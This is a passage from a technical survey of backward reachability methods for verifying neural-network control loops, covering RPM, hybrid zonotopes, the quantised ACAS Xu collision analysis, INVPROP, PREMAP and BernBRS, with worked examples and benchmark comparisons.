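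On Attitude, the baseline, HyBReach-MILP, also used a coarser approximation than DRiPy. OVERT's parameter N, which controls the number of linear pieces, was 2 for DRiPy but 1 for HyBReach-MILP, which timed out at N = 2. For x² on [0, 2], using one secant instead of two raises the largest gap from the curve from 1/4 to 1. Some of the baseline's extra volume must come from this difference, but the experiment does not measure how much.

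Comparing the two versions of DRiPy avoids both problems with the baseline, so it gives better evidence that domain refinement works for nonlinear plants. The gain varies greatly from plant to plant. On Attitude, refinement alone made the set about 200 times smaller and took 15 times as long. On Unicycle, it made the set nearly four times smaller and took 31 times as long.

For Attitude, the operating region has a volume of about 593,000. The baseline's set was 63% as large as the region, so it would be of little use in a proof. The refined set is only 0.02% as large as the region, but it still has roughly 290,000 times the volume of the unsafe region, which is 0.00043. Some of that growth over five steps may be real, because the aircraft's orientation changes quickly in parts of the region. The reported volumes do not separate real growth from approximation error, since there is no estimate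 of the true set to compare them with.

The Unicycle benchmark defines an operating region with speeds from −1 to 1, but the car starts at about 1.5. If these numbers are correct, the starting set lies outside the region that the backward analysis covers, so the sets in the table provide no guarantees about that start. They are still useful for comparing the methods.

All of these methods depend on MILPs, which limits the size of network they can handle. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) replaces the MILPs with CLIPPER, a forward algorithm that reduces each polyhedral enclosure to one linear lower and one linear upper bound over a box. For x² on [0, 2], these could be 2x − 1 and 2x, which are 1 apart. A CROWN-like calculation can then propagate bounds through the plant and the network together, over many time steps.

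When the result is too loose, CLIPPER either splits the range of a state variable or fixes a ReLU as on or off. Splitting the range of x at 1 reduces the distance between the bounds on x² from 1 to 1/4. The resulting cases are independent enough for a graphics processor to bound many in parallel. CLIPPER also accepts activation functions that a MILP cannot encode exactly.

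## Exact sets from polytopes, hybrid zonotopes and quantised states

A box or a single convex polytope around a backprojection set usually contains some harmless states. For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, the exact set is also within reach, because the whole loop is piecewise linear. In any region of the state space where no ReLU switches, the next state is C x + d, with a fixed matrix C and a fixed vector d. If the target is the polytope Hx ≤ h, the states in that region that lead to it are those with

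H C x ≤ h − H d.

These inequalities and the region's boundaries describe a polytope, and the exact set is the union of these polytopes over all regions. The calculation never inverts C, so it works even when many states share a successor. In the earlier example where the next state is |x| and the target is [1, 2], the region x ≤ 0 contributes [−2, −1] and the region x ≥ 0 contributes [1, 2].

A network can have a very large number of regions. An algorithm can list them one at a time or describe them all with one system of constraints. Another approach rounds the state before passing it to the network, which leaves only finitely many inputs to check.

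### Walking from one polytope to the next

In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2020) list the regions by moving from each one to its neighbours. They identify a region by its activation pattern, a string of ones and zeros that records which hidden neurons are on. N neurons have 2ᴺ possible patterns, but most never occur for any input. For a network with n inputs, Nⁿ is usually a better estimate of the number that occur.

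The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a state, run the network and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down one inequality per neuron. Under a fixed pattern, each neuron's input is a linear function of the state, and the pattern fixes its sign.
3. Remove the inequalities that do not form part of the region's boundary. An LP can test each one by checking whether the others already imply it. A quick comparison with a bounding box finds about 90% of the redundant ones without this test.
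4. Cross each remaining boundary by switching the neuron that defines it, and work out the pattern on the other side. Switching one neuron can change the inequalities of neurons in later layers, so this update goes through the network layer by layer.
5. Repeat from step 2 for every new pattern until none remain.

In the one-dimensional example, a search starting at x = 0 finds the first ReLU on and the second off, with boundaries at −1 and 1. Crossing these boundaries gives the other two rows of the table. The search never reaches the fourth pattern, with the first ReLU off and the second on, because that would require both x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1.

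To go back T steps, Vincent and Schwager connect T copies of the network end to end and run the same search on the longer network. Their networks model the dynamics, not a controller attached to a separate plant, but a linear plant can be made part of the network. Over a bounded region, ReLU(x + M) − M equals x if M is large enough, so a few extra ReLUs can carry the state unchanged to the last layer, which then computes A x + B π(x) + c. These ReLUs are always on, so they add no regions.

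Their first test used a network with 12 hidden neurons, trained to model the motion of a damped pendulum in 0.1-second steps. Fifty copies together formed a network of 600 hidden neurons. For angles up to 90° and rotation rates up to 90° per second in either direction, the algorithm found 2,781 regions, far fewer than the rough estimate of 600² = 360,000. The forward calculation took 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop.

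The backward calculation showed that only states with a positive angle bring the pendulum close to rest at the bottom after 50 steps. A real pendulum behaves the same way on both sides, so the result exposed a fault in the learned model.

The second test used networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The property to check was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Vincent and Schwager compared RPM with the fastest earlier exact method, which stores each polytope as a lattice of its faces, and with two solvers, Reluplex and Marabou:

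| Network | Result | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | violated | 0.01 s | 6.66 s | 2.15 s | 0.70 s |
| N₁,₈ | violated | 0.01 s | 5.45 s | 4.32 s | 1.49 s |
| N₃,₈ | holds | 19.72 s | 9.35 s | 231.28 s | 40.13 s |
| N₅,₆ | holds | 31.92 s | 17.28 s | 366.39 s | 54.07 s |

RPM is much faster when the property fails because it can stop at the first region that contains a bad input. The face-lattice method works through the network layer by layer, so it has no complete region until the end. When the property holds, both methods have to cover every region, and RPM takes about twice as long as the face-lattice method.

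A later paper with the same main title, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022), speeds up the backward search for networks that are homeomorphisms, meaning continuous one-to-one maps with a continuous inverse. For such a map, the set of states that lead to a connected target is also connected, so the search can cover it by stepping between neighbouring regions without leaving the set. The closed-loop network for TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along a runway, is a homeomorphism. The paper also uses the list of regions to compute sets that the system never leaves and sets from which it settles at an equilibrium.

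### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope describes a union of polytopes without listing them. The simplest version, an ordinary zonotope, consists of a centre and several vectors called generators. Each point in the set is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A square is a zonotope with two generators, one horizontal and one vertical.

A hybrid zonotope adds generators whose multipliers must be exactly −1 or 1, along with equations that link the multipliers:

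Z = { c + G ξ + S σ : A ξ + D σ = b }.

Here c is the centre, every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1, and every entry of σ is either −1 or 1. The columns of G are the continuous generators, and those of S are the binary generators. Each choice of σ gives one convex polytope, which is empty if the equations have no solution. With k binary generators, the set has up to 2ᵏ pieces.

The set [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2] needs one generator of each type and no equations:

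x = 0.5 ξ + 1.5 σ.

Setting σ = 1 gives [1, 2], and σ = −1 gives [−2, −1].

### From one ReLU to the exact one-step set

Zhang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (not the group behind CROWN) use hybrid zonotopes to compute exact backprojection sets for linear plants. They start with the graph of a single ReLU. If its input z lies between l and r, with l < 0 < r, the graph is two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (r, r). One binary generator is enough to choose between them.

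In the compact form that the same group published later, the input z and output h of the ReLU are

z = (r/2)(1 − ξ₂) + (l/2)(ξ₁ + σ),

h = (r/2)(1 − ξ₂),

with the equations ξ₁ + ξ₃ + σ = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − σ = 1.

If σ = 1, the second equation forces ξ₂ = 1, so h = 0 and z ranges from l to 0. If σ = −1, the first equation forces ξ₁ = 1, so z and h are equal and range from 0 to r. The multipliers ξ₃ and ξ₄ don't affect the point, but are needed because a hybrid zonotope allows equations and not inequalities.

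The algorithm builds the graph of the whole network one hidden layer at a time, starting from the operating region X. For each layer, it applies the weights and biases, which transforms only the centre and the generators, and then attaches the graph of one ReLU to each entry. After the last layer, it pairs the original states with the outputs to give the set of all pairs (x, u) with x in X and u = π(x).

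The interval from l to r only has to contain every neuron's input. Zhang and colleagues use ±100 in one experiment and ±400 in another. Wide intervals do not make the result looser, as they do in CROWN, because the two segments still follow the ReLU exactly. The number of generators grows linearly with the number of neurons, rather than exponentially as in the group's previous construction.

Adding one more group of equations gives the one-step set. A pair (x, u) from the network's graph leads to the target if A x + B u equals some point of the target. The algorithm writes the target as a hybrid zonotope too, sets A x + B u equal to that expression, and keeps only the x part of each pair. This involves stacking matrices, with no optimisation. The result is again a hybrid zonotope, so it can serve as the target for the next step back, and no error builds up.

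The sets also remain exact under control limits. The two extra ReLUs that keep a control within its limits introduced error in CROWN, but here their graphs are exact.

### An exact safety test

Even an exact description of a set does not make it obvious which states the set contains, so Zhang and colleagues use a MILP to check whether the starting set overlaps Pₜ. The MILP requires the same state to belong to both sets, leaves the continuous multipliers unbounded, and minimises their largest absolute value. The sets overlap if and only if this minimum is at most 1.

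Take the starting set [0.2, 0.6] in the example where the next state is |x|. Its states have the form 0.4 + 0.2η, with η between −1 and 1, so an overlap requires

0.5 ξ + 1.5 σ = 0.4 + 0.2 η.

With σ = 1, the smallest bound on |ξ| and |η| is the m that satisfies 1.5 − 0.5m = 0.4 + 0.2m, which is about 1.57. With σ = −1, the smallest bound is about 2.71. Both values are above 1, so no starting state leads to the target. In this example P₂ equals P₁, so the same test covers every horizon. A method that puts one interval around the two pieces would get [−2, 2] and raise a false alarm.

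Because the sets are exact, a failed test means that the system enters the target from at least one starting state, and the MILP solution includes such a state.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the double integrator, using a controller with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and controls limited to [−1, 1]. They tried to show that a small starting set never reaches a small unsafe square within five steps. Constructing the five exact sets took 0.007 seconds, and solving the MILPs, which proved the loop safe, took 0.560 seconds. With their default settings, BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP both produced sets that overlapped the starting set. Splitting the region more finely might have removed these false alarms, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

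Describing the exact set takes little computation (0.007 seconds), but answering a question about it still requires solving a MILP (0.560 seconds). These results therefore do not really contradict Rober and colleagues, who call the exact set intractable. If the MILPs take too long, letting every σ vary between −1 and 1 turns them into LPs. The sets then become convex outer approximations, and false alarms are possible again.

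The same caution applies to the second experiment, on the learned pendulum model. The method produced 50 exact sets in 0.891 seconds, compared with 69.844 seconds for RPM, but RPM returns the polytopes themselves, while a hybrid zonotope gives only the constraints that define them. The fifth set has 60 binary multipliers, and so more than 10¹⁸ combinations of their values. Only 31 combinations satisfy the equations, one for each polytope in the set, and listing the polytopes still requires finding those 31.

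### Envelopes for nonlinear plants

A hybrid zonotope has flat faces, so it cannot match the curved graph of a nonlinear plant. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore enclose the graph in an envelope, a hybrid zonotope that contains every triple (x, u, y) in which y is the plant's next state. The computed set consists of the states x for which

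- (x, u) is in the network's graph,
- (x, u, y) is in the envelope,
- y is in the target.

If the real loop takes x to the target, the real triple satisfies all of these conditions, so the result is an outer approximation. Like BReach-MILP, the method represents the network exactly and relaxes the plant, but its result can have several separate, slanted pieces, where BReach-MILP would put one box around them.

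The paper compares two ways to build the envelope. Special ordered sets, a technique from optimisation, join points on the function's graph with straight lines and then thicken the lines by the largest error found anywhere. OVERT uses separate upper and lower bounds, so its envelope can be thin where the function is nearly straight. For a function of one variable with N breakpoints, the sizes are:

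| | Special ordered sets | OVERT |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous generators | 2N + 2 | 4N − 4 |
| Binary generators | N − 1 | N − 1 |
| Equations | N + 4 | 2N |
| Thickness of the envelope | the same everywhere | varies, zero at both ends |

With ten breakpoints, OVERT needs 36 continuous generators, compared with 22 for an enclosure of a single thickness. Both need nine binary generators, and only the binary generators make the solver branch. OVERT is usually tighter because a single thickness must be large enough to cover the error where the function curves most.

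An envelope over the whole operating region is loose, so the algorithm refines it much as DRIP does. It first computes the sets for all steps and puts a box around the states and controls that remain at each step. It then builds new envelopes over these boxes and repeats the calculation. Only the variables that enter the plant nonlinearly need tighter intervals, so the algorithm solves fewer MILPs to find the boxes.

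The test plant was a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches:

x₁(t+1) = x₁ + 0.3x₂,

x₂(t+1) = 0.3x₁ + 0.82x₂ − 0.3x₁³ + 0.3u.

The cubic term is the only nonlinear part, so refinement needs a new interval only for x₁. With a ReLU controller with layers of 10 and 5 neurons, refinement removed much of the excess from the sets, and OVERT gave tighter sets than special ordered sets did. Rounds of refinement after the first added computation time but did not reduce the error of the five-step set.

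A second controller used tanh. Because tanh is also curved, each one needs its own envelope, and the network is no longer represented exactly. With OVERT and seven breakpoints, a tanh takes six binary generators, while a ReLU takes one. Zhang and colleagues checked both results against sampled trajectories, and every sample that reached the target started inside the computed sets. The experiments cover only one plant with two state variables and do not include BReach-MILP, so they do not show how much the more flexible shapes gain over boxes.

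### Networks with memory

A recurrent network keeps an internal memory, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. The same physical state can therefore have different successors, depending on the contents of that memory. The usual way of going back several steps does not work here, because the states two steps before the target are not simply the predecessors of those one step before it.

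*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* solves this by following the loop forward from every state in the operating region, with the memory initially set to zero. It pairs each starting state with the state it leads to t steps later, and the set of these pairs is a hybrid zonotope. The exact backward set consists of the first states of all pairs whose second state lies in the target. Fixing the first state gives the forward set.

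The number of binary generators rises with every neuron and every step, so the paper lets the user set a cap. CROWN first identifies the ReLUs that cannot switch and so need no binary generator. If too many others remain, the method ranks them by

|l| r / 2,

the area of the triangle that encloses the two segments of the graph. The ReLUs with the largest triangles stay exact up to the cap. For the others, the method relaxes σ as before, which replaces the two segments by the triangle.

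A ReLU with inputs from −1 to 3 has a triangle of area 1.5, while one with inputs from −0.1 to 5 has a triangle of area 0.25. The second would lose its binary generator first, even though its input range is wider. The ranking covers all layers and time steps at once, whereas most earlier methods chose separately within each layer. Raising the cap never makes the result looser, and the result is exact once the cap covers every ReLU that can switch.

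The main example has two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables. One small recurrent network models the carts and another controls them. In the forward analysis from a small starting set, only nine ReLUs could switch by the fifth step. A cap of nine therefore gave exact sets, while a cap of two gave visibly larger ones. The backward analysis found the starting states that lead to a chosen unsafe region, and the forward analysis traced the paths from them. Any guarantee applies to the learned model of the carts, and that model's errors would need separate treatment.

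### Rounding the state before the network reads it

All these methods depend on the network's internal structure and need more computation as the number of neurons grows. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoid both problems by adding a rounding step in front of the network. They divide the state space into small cells and give the network the same representative input for every state in a cell, so the controller behaves like a large lookup table. Running the network once gives its output for the whole cell, whatever the network's size or activation function.

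ACAS Xu was originally a very large table of advisories. Its developers compressed this table by a factor of about 1,000 into 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The active network depends on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

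Researchers had often verified single decisions of these networks, as in the RPM test above. Such a check does not show that the aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how they move and on all the later advisories. Bak and Tran analysed the full loop under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They define a collision as a near miss, with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation.

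Under a fixed advisory, the motion over one second is a linear map of eight variables, the positions and velocities of both aircraft. This map has an inverse, so the analysis can run it backward exactly. The network itself never has to run backward, because there are only five advisories and the search can try each one:

1. Divide the collision states into small polytopes, each with an assumed last advisory.
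2. Run the motion back by one second under that advisory.
3. Find all the cells that the resulting polytope overlaps, and run the network once for each cell and each possible earlier advisory.
4. Keep the cells in which the network really gives the assumed advisory. If it does so in all of them, continue with the whole polytope. Otherwise, continue with the kept parts separately.
5. Report a possible collision if a kept cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, the range at which the system becomes active. If every branch runs out of predecessors first, the rounded system is safe.

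Each backward step is exact for the rounded system. When the search finds a possible collision, Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft stay apart in the replay, Bak and Tran halve the cells and search again.

### Unsafe encounters in ACAS Xu

The first attempt covered all speeds and angles the networks were trained for. Cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states to trace back. The search usually found a collision within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the original networks failed in the same encounters.

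In one case, the aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was flying at only 140 feet per second against the intruder's 1,113 and could not get away in time. A longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the aircraft had already cleared the path of an intruder coming up from behind, but the system turned it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

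A third encounter lasted 159 seconds and involved a slow intruder. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the angle the likely cause. Rober and colleagues' ground robot had a similar fault, although the jump there was in the network's output rather than its input.

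Most of the collisions occurred when the controlled aircraft was slow and the intruder was fast, so Bak and Tran then restricted the controlled aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Using smaller cells, they proved the rounded system safe at these speeds after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. When the controlled aircraft flew at between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision in the original system.

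They also ran 150 million random simulations for aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million for aircraft whose altitudes converge. The simulations did find collisions, but not the extreme ones:

| | Simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision, converging altitudes | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
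| Slowest intruder in a collision, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

With converging altitudes, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced 0.07 collisions on average, so an engineer who ran a single batch would most likely have seen none.

An earlier forward analysis proved a simpler version of the system safe at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, using 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, the backward search proved the larger networks safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 processors, which is at most about two hours of processor time. But the forward method can also account for sensor errors and pilot delay, and its proof does not depend on rounding.

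### How rounding changes the controller

Rober and colleagues object that the rounding step changes the network's overall behaviour. They add that the method does not consider networks with continuous outputs. This matters because the search relies on trying every possible advisory.

The one-dimensional example shows that quantising the state can wrongly add states to a backward reachable set or remove them from it. Suppose the network receives the state rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.8. At 0.3, it receives 0 and outputs 0, so the rounded loop stays in the obstacle [−1, 1] forever, while the original loop leaves it after two steps. At 0.45, the network receives 0.8, and the rounded loop moves to 1.25, outside the obstacle. The original loop moves to 0.9, which is still inside, so a one-step analysis of the rounded loop would miss this state.

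The objection does not affect the collisions, because Bak and Tran confirmed them with the original networks. The favourable assumptions even strengthen this finding, since the system fails with perfect sensors and an intruder that never manoeuvres. The safety proof for fast aircraft, however, covers only the rounded system. Bak and Tran prove that repeatedly halving the cells ends either in a safety proof for the rounded system or in a collision of the original one, but they point out that the first outcome does not guarantee that the original is safe.

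They propose putting the rounding step into the aircraft as well, so that it flies with the verified controller. They expect this to reduce performance slightly but make the analysis much simpler.

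## Bounding the inputs of a network from its outputs

Most of the methods described so far treat the plant and the controller separately. Merging them into one network turns the backprojection set into a preimage, the set of inputs for which a network's output lies in a given region. Researchers also study the preimages of networks that are not controllers, such as image classifiers, so their tools can also help with backward analysis.

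### Plant and controller as one network

For a linear plant, the merged network needs a few extra ReLUs that are always on and carry the state to the last layer, as described for RPM. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, write them as ReLU(x − m) + m, where m is a lower limit on x. For the one-dimensional example over [−2, 2], the merged network is

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 3.

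CROWN does not have to relax the new ReLU. The formula ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) also equals x and needs no lower limit m, but CROWN would have to relax both ReLUs if x could be either positive or negative.

To go back several steps, Kotha and colleagues connect copies of the merged network end to end, as in RPM. The last layer of each copy and the first layer of the next are both linear, so they combine into one. For the double integrator, ten copies of a three-layer network make a network of 21 layers instead of 30. The preimage of the target under this network is P₁₀.

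The merged network reproduces the loop exactly if the plant is linear. The analyst must first linearise or otherwise approximate a nonlinear plant. The guarantee then covers only the approximate plant, unless the analysis also bounds the approximation error.

### Using the target to narrow the hidden neurons

CROWN computes the range of each hidden neuron from the input region alone. In backward analysis, that region starts out large, so the ranges are wide, even though most inputs in it never lead to the target. Kotha and colleagues' INVPROP algorithm uses the target to narrow these ranges.

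The paper shows the potential gain with a network that outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), where x lies between −2 and 2 and the target is [1, 1.02]. The input of the first ReLU is x. The constraints before this ReLU allow −2 to 2, and the constraints after it allow anything up to 1.02, so the two ranges overlap from −2 to 1.02. Applying both sets of constraints together leaves only 0 to 0.01, because a negative x would make the output less than 1, and for any other x the output is 2x + 1. This range is about 300 times narrower than the overlap.

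INVPROP brings the target into the calculation through Lagrange multipliers. Suppose the target is Hx ≤ h, and we want a lower limit on some linear function c·x over the states that lead to it. For such a state, no entry of H f(x) − h is positive, so any vector γ of non-negative numbers satisfies

c·x ≥ c·x + γ·(H f(x) − h).

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole region is therefore a lower bound on c·x. The target no longer appears as a separate constraint, so a CROWN-like calculation can bound this minimum. Setting all the multipliers, which are the entries of γ, to zero ignores the target and gives the ordinary forward bound.

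In the one-dimensional example, we can use this to find an upper limit on the states that lead to the target [−1, 1]. Any such state has f(x) ≤ 1, so

x ≤ x + γ(1 − f(x)).

Over [−2, 2], CROWN gives f(x) ≥ 1.75x − 0.5. Substituting this lower bound gives

x ≤ (1 − 1.75γ)x + 1.5γ.

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its maximum over [−2, 2] is at one end and equals 2|1 − 1.75γ| + 1.5γ.

| Multiplier γ | Upper limit on x |
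|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4/7 | 6/7 |
| 1 | 3 |

All four limits are valid, and 6/7 is the tightest that any γ can give. BReach-LP found the same limit by solving an LP, because choosing the best multiplier is the dual of that LP. INVPROP needs no LP solver. It improves γ and the slopes of the ReLUs' lower lines together by gradient ascent, and the limit is valid whenever it stops.

The same calculation works if c·x is replaced by the input of any hidden neuron. In the example, the limits of ±6/7 determine whether each ReLU is on or off, so the next round gives the exact set, as DRIP's second pass did.

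When there are several inputs, narrowing the neurons' ranges can give tighter bounds than shrinking the input region. Suppose a state has two variables a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the target requires ReLU(a − b) ≥ 0.5. Initially, a − b can be anything from −2 to 2, and the upper line of the ReLU shows only that a − b ≥ −1. The smallest box around the remaining states is still the whole square, so a method that keeps only a box makes no progress. INVPROP keeps the neuron's new range, −1 to 2, and draws a tighter upper line over it. Repeating this raises the lower limit on a − b from −1 to −0.25, then to 0.3125, and then to the exact value of 0.5. DRIP's polytopes would also preserve the constraint on a − b, but DRIP has to list their vertices.

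The full algorithm has four stages:

1. Compute a rough range for every neuron by working forward from the input region.
2. Starting at the last hidden layer and moving towards the input, tighten the lower and upper limits of each neuron.
3. Repeat stage 2 as long as the limits on the inputs keep improving.
4. Bound c·x for a chosen set of directions c. The resulting inequalities describe a polytope around the preimage.

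The bounds must be tightened repeatedly because tighter bounds in one layer can help tighten those in every other layer, including earlier ones. In a ten-step test, repeated tightening narrowed the ranges in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the final set by four orders of magnitude. The computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, which Kotha and colleagues name as a limitation.

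### INVPROP on the two control benchmarks

Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBReach-LP over ten steps of the double integrator, describing each set by 40 lines at evenly spaced angles. INVPROP took 17.9 seconds without splitting the region, and its final set had 1.46 times the area of the true set. ReBReach-LP took 42.9 seconds, and its final set had 4,021 times the true area even though it split the region. The control experiments ran on ordinary processors, so INVPROP's speed advantage did not come from a graphics processor.

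INVPROP's sets are tighter partly because they are polytopes with up to 40 sides, while ReBReach-LP returns boxes. But a box around a two-dimensional set rarely has thousands of times its area unless the set is extremely thin and slanted, so most of the difference probably comes from INVPROP's tighter bounds and its use of the original target throughout the ten steps. DRIP also uses polytopes and would have been a closer comparison. Kotha and colleagues left it out because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps, though they report that INVPROP gave tighter bounds than DRIP in preliminary tests.

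The second benchmark was the quadrotor with six state variables. INVPROP bounded only the three position coordinates, so both methods returned boxes:

| Method | Volume of the position box | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP, one cell | 64 | 11.8 s |
| ReBReach-LP, 15,625 cells | 0.064 | 662 s |
| INVPROP, one cell | 0.0000249 | 214 s |

Kotha and colleagues report a 257-fold improvement over the finely split baseline, but the two volumes they list differ by a factor of about 2,570. A safety proof does not need such a small set. Rober and colleagues' guided partitioning proved the quadrotor safe in 28 seconds, though on a different computer.

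A single convex polytope cannot match a preimage that has holes or separate pieces, however tight the bounds are. For such preimages, INVPROP can split the input region and return a union of polytopes. Kotha and colleagues tested this on a classifier with two inputs by bounding the set of inputs it treats as similar to its training data. A single polytope had 4.39 times the area of the true set, while a union of four had 1.14 times the area and took 12 seconds to compute. An exact MILP encoding without splitting took 1,562 seconds and still gave 1.47 times the true area, because its result was convex.

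### PREMAP and its unions of polytopes

INVPROP gives only outer approximations because it derives conditions that an input must satisfy if its output lies in the target. An inner approximation requires a condition on the input that guarantees an output in the target. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for ReLU networks that can compute either kind of approximation.

PREMAP applies CROWN-like bounds to each row of H f(x) ≤ h. If the upper bound on H f(x) is at most h in every row, the output is certainly in the target. If the lower bound exceeds h in any row, the output is certainly outside. The inputs whose upper bounds satisfy every row therefore form an inner polytope, and the inputs whose lower bounds satisfy every row form an outer one.

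In the one-dimensional example, the next state lies between 1.75x − 0.5 and 1.75x + 0.5 over [−2, 2]. The inner set is therefore [−2/7, 2/7] and the outer set is [−6/7, 6/7]. The true set, [−0.5, 0.5], lies between them.

To narrow the gap, PREMAP repeatedly splits the region in two and computes new polytopes for each part. The parts do not overlap, so the volumes of their polytopes add up. At each step, PREMAP splits the part with the largest gap in volume between the polytope and the true preimage, as estimated from random samples. As in guided partitioning, the samples only guide the splitting, so sampling errors cannot invalidate the result.

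PREMAP can split a part in two ways:

- An input split halves the range of one input. PREMAP tries every input and keeps the split that it estimates will improve the volume most.
- A ReLU split separates the states for which a chosen ReLU is on from those for which it is off. PREMAP prefers the ReLU that divides the volume most evenly.

Input splits suit controllers with few state variables. A ReLU split is more useful with many inputs, because it removes the relaxation error of that ReLU in both parts. In the example, splitting on both ReLUs produces the three rows of the table in the first section, with no approximation. In deeper layers, the boundary between on and off is usually not a straight line in the input space, so PREMAP has to describe each part with linear bounds on the neuron.

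PREMAP also chooses the slopes of the ReLUs' lower lines to improve the polytope's volume. This choice can greatly affect inner sets. Suppose we split the example's input range at zero. Over [0, 2], the second ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1. CROWN's standard rule gives its lower line a slope of 1, so the next state is at most x + 1. This bound guarantees that the next state is in the target only at x = 0. With a slope of 0, the upper bound is 2x, and the inner set extends to 0.5, which is exact. Both lower lines enclose the same area with the ReLU's graph, so they tie under the usual criterion of least area.

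Inner polytopes can also be used to prove that the network's output lies in the target for at least a given proportion of a region, such as 90%. Zhang and colleagues found PREMAP competitive with INVPROP on neural controllers. A successor, PREMAP2, chooses splits better and computes tighter bounds. According to *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), PREMAP2 makes certification practical for convolutional networks, though larger ones remain future work. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) computes inner approximations for nonlinear plants by bounding the plant's dynamics as well.

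### Networks with polynomial activations

BernBRS, the method of Albool and Shoukry, computes inner and outer sets in a single run, but for networks that use polynomial activations instead of ReLU. Khedr and Shoukry (2024) introduced these networks in *DeepBern-Nets*. The polynomials are easier to bound than ReLU, and each neuron learns its own during training.

The polynomials are written in Bernstein form. On an interval from l to u, let t = (z − l)/(u − l). A polynomial of degree n is then

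σ(z) = sum over i from 0 to n of cᵢ · C(n, i) · tⁱ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the binomial coefficient. The factors that multiply the coefficients cᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. The value of the polynomial is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients, and it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. If the coefficients never decrease from c₀ to cₙ, the polynomial never decreases either.

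For example, z² has the coefficients 1, −1, 1 on [−1, 1], which give the loose range from −1 to 1. On [0, 1], the coefficients are 0, 0, 1, which give the exact range and show that the function is increasing. A short calculation converts the coefficients for one interval into those for any smaller interval.

BernBRS processes one region at a time, each consisting of a box of inputs and a permitted range for every neuron. Forward bounding encloses each activation between two parallel lines and combines these lines into bounds on the output, much as CROWN does. The coefficients determine how far apart the lines must be. For z² on [0, 1], they give the lines z and z − 0.5. BernBRS cuts every neuron's interval in half and uses the coefficients of both halves, which in this example raises the lower line to z − 0.25, the highest possible with this slope.

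Backward contraction then propagates the target through the layers towards the input. Suppose a network outputs z₁² + z₂², with both z₁ and z₂ between 0 and 1, and the target requires at least 1.5. Neither square can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.5. Since z² is increasing on this interval, BernBRS can invert it to get a lower bound of about 0.707 for both z₁ and z₂. It finds this bound by bisection and keeps the outer end of the last interval, so it cannot cut off a valid input. The shorter range reduces the distance between the two parallel lines that bound z² from 0.25 to about 0.02. BernBRS alternates bounding and contraction because each makes the other tighter.

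If the bounds show that every remaining input leads to the target, BernBRS adds the whole region to the inner set. If they show that no remaining input can lead there, it discards the region. Otherwise, it splits the region where splitting should tighten the bounds most.

Because the lines are parallel, the gap between the output's upper and lower bounds is a sum with one term per neuron. Each term is the distance between the neuron's lines multiplied by the size of that neuron's effect on the output. Halving a neuron's range reduces this distance to about a quarter, and should reduce the neuron's term by the same proportion. Halving an input's range reduces the terms of many neurons by smaller amounts. BernBRS estimates both reductions and chooses the better split.

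With many inputs, halving a neuron's range can be wasteful because random inputs usually produce values in a narrow band near the middle. BernBRS can instead restrict several neurons at once to within four standard deviations of their sampled means. For p neurons, this gives at most 2p + 1 regions rather than 3ᵖ. The regions still cover every input, including the rare ones outside the bands.

Albool and Shoukry first compared BernBRS with CROWN on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. As a baseline, they adapted CROWN to Bernstein activations, combined it with input splitting and gave it about as much time as BernBRS. In all 108 runs, the baseline's inner set covered none of the true preimage, and in 105 runs its outer set was the entire input box. Input splitting is unlikely to work here because the baseline's median of 4,095 splits is enough to halve only 12 inputs once each,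 and the images have at least 784 inputs.

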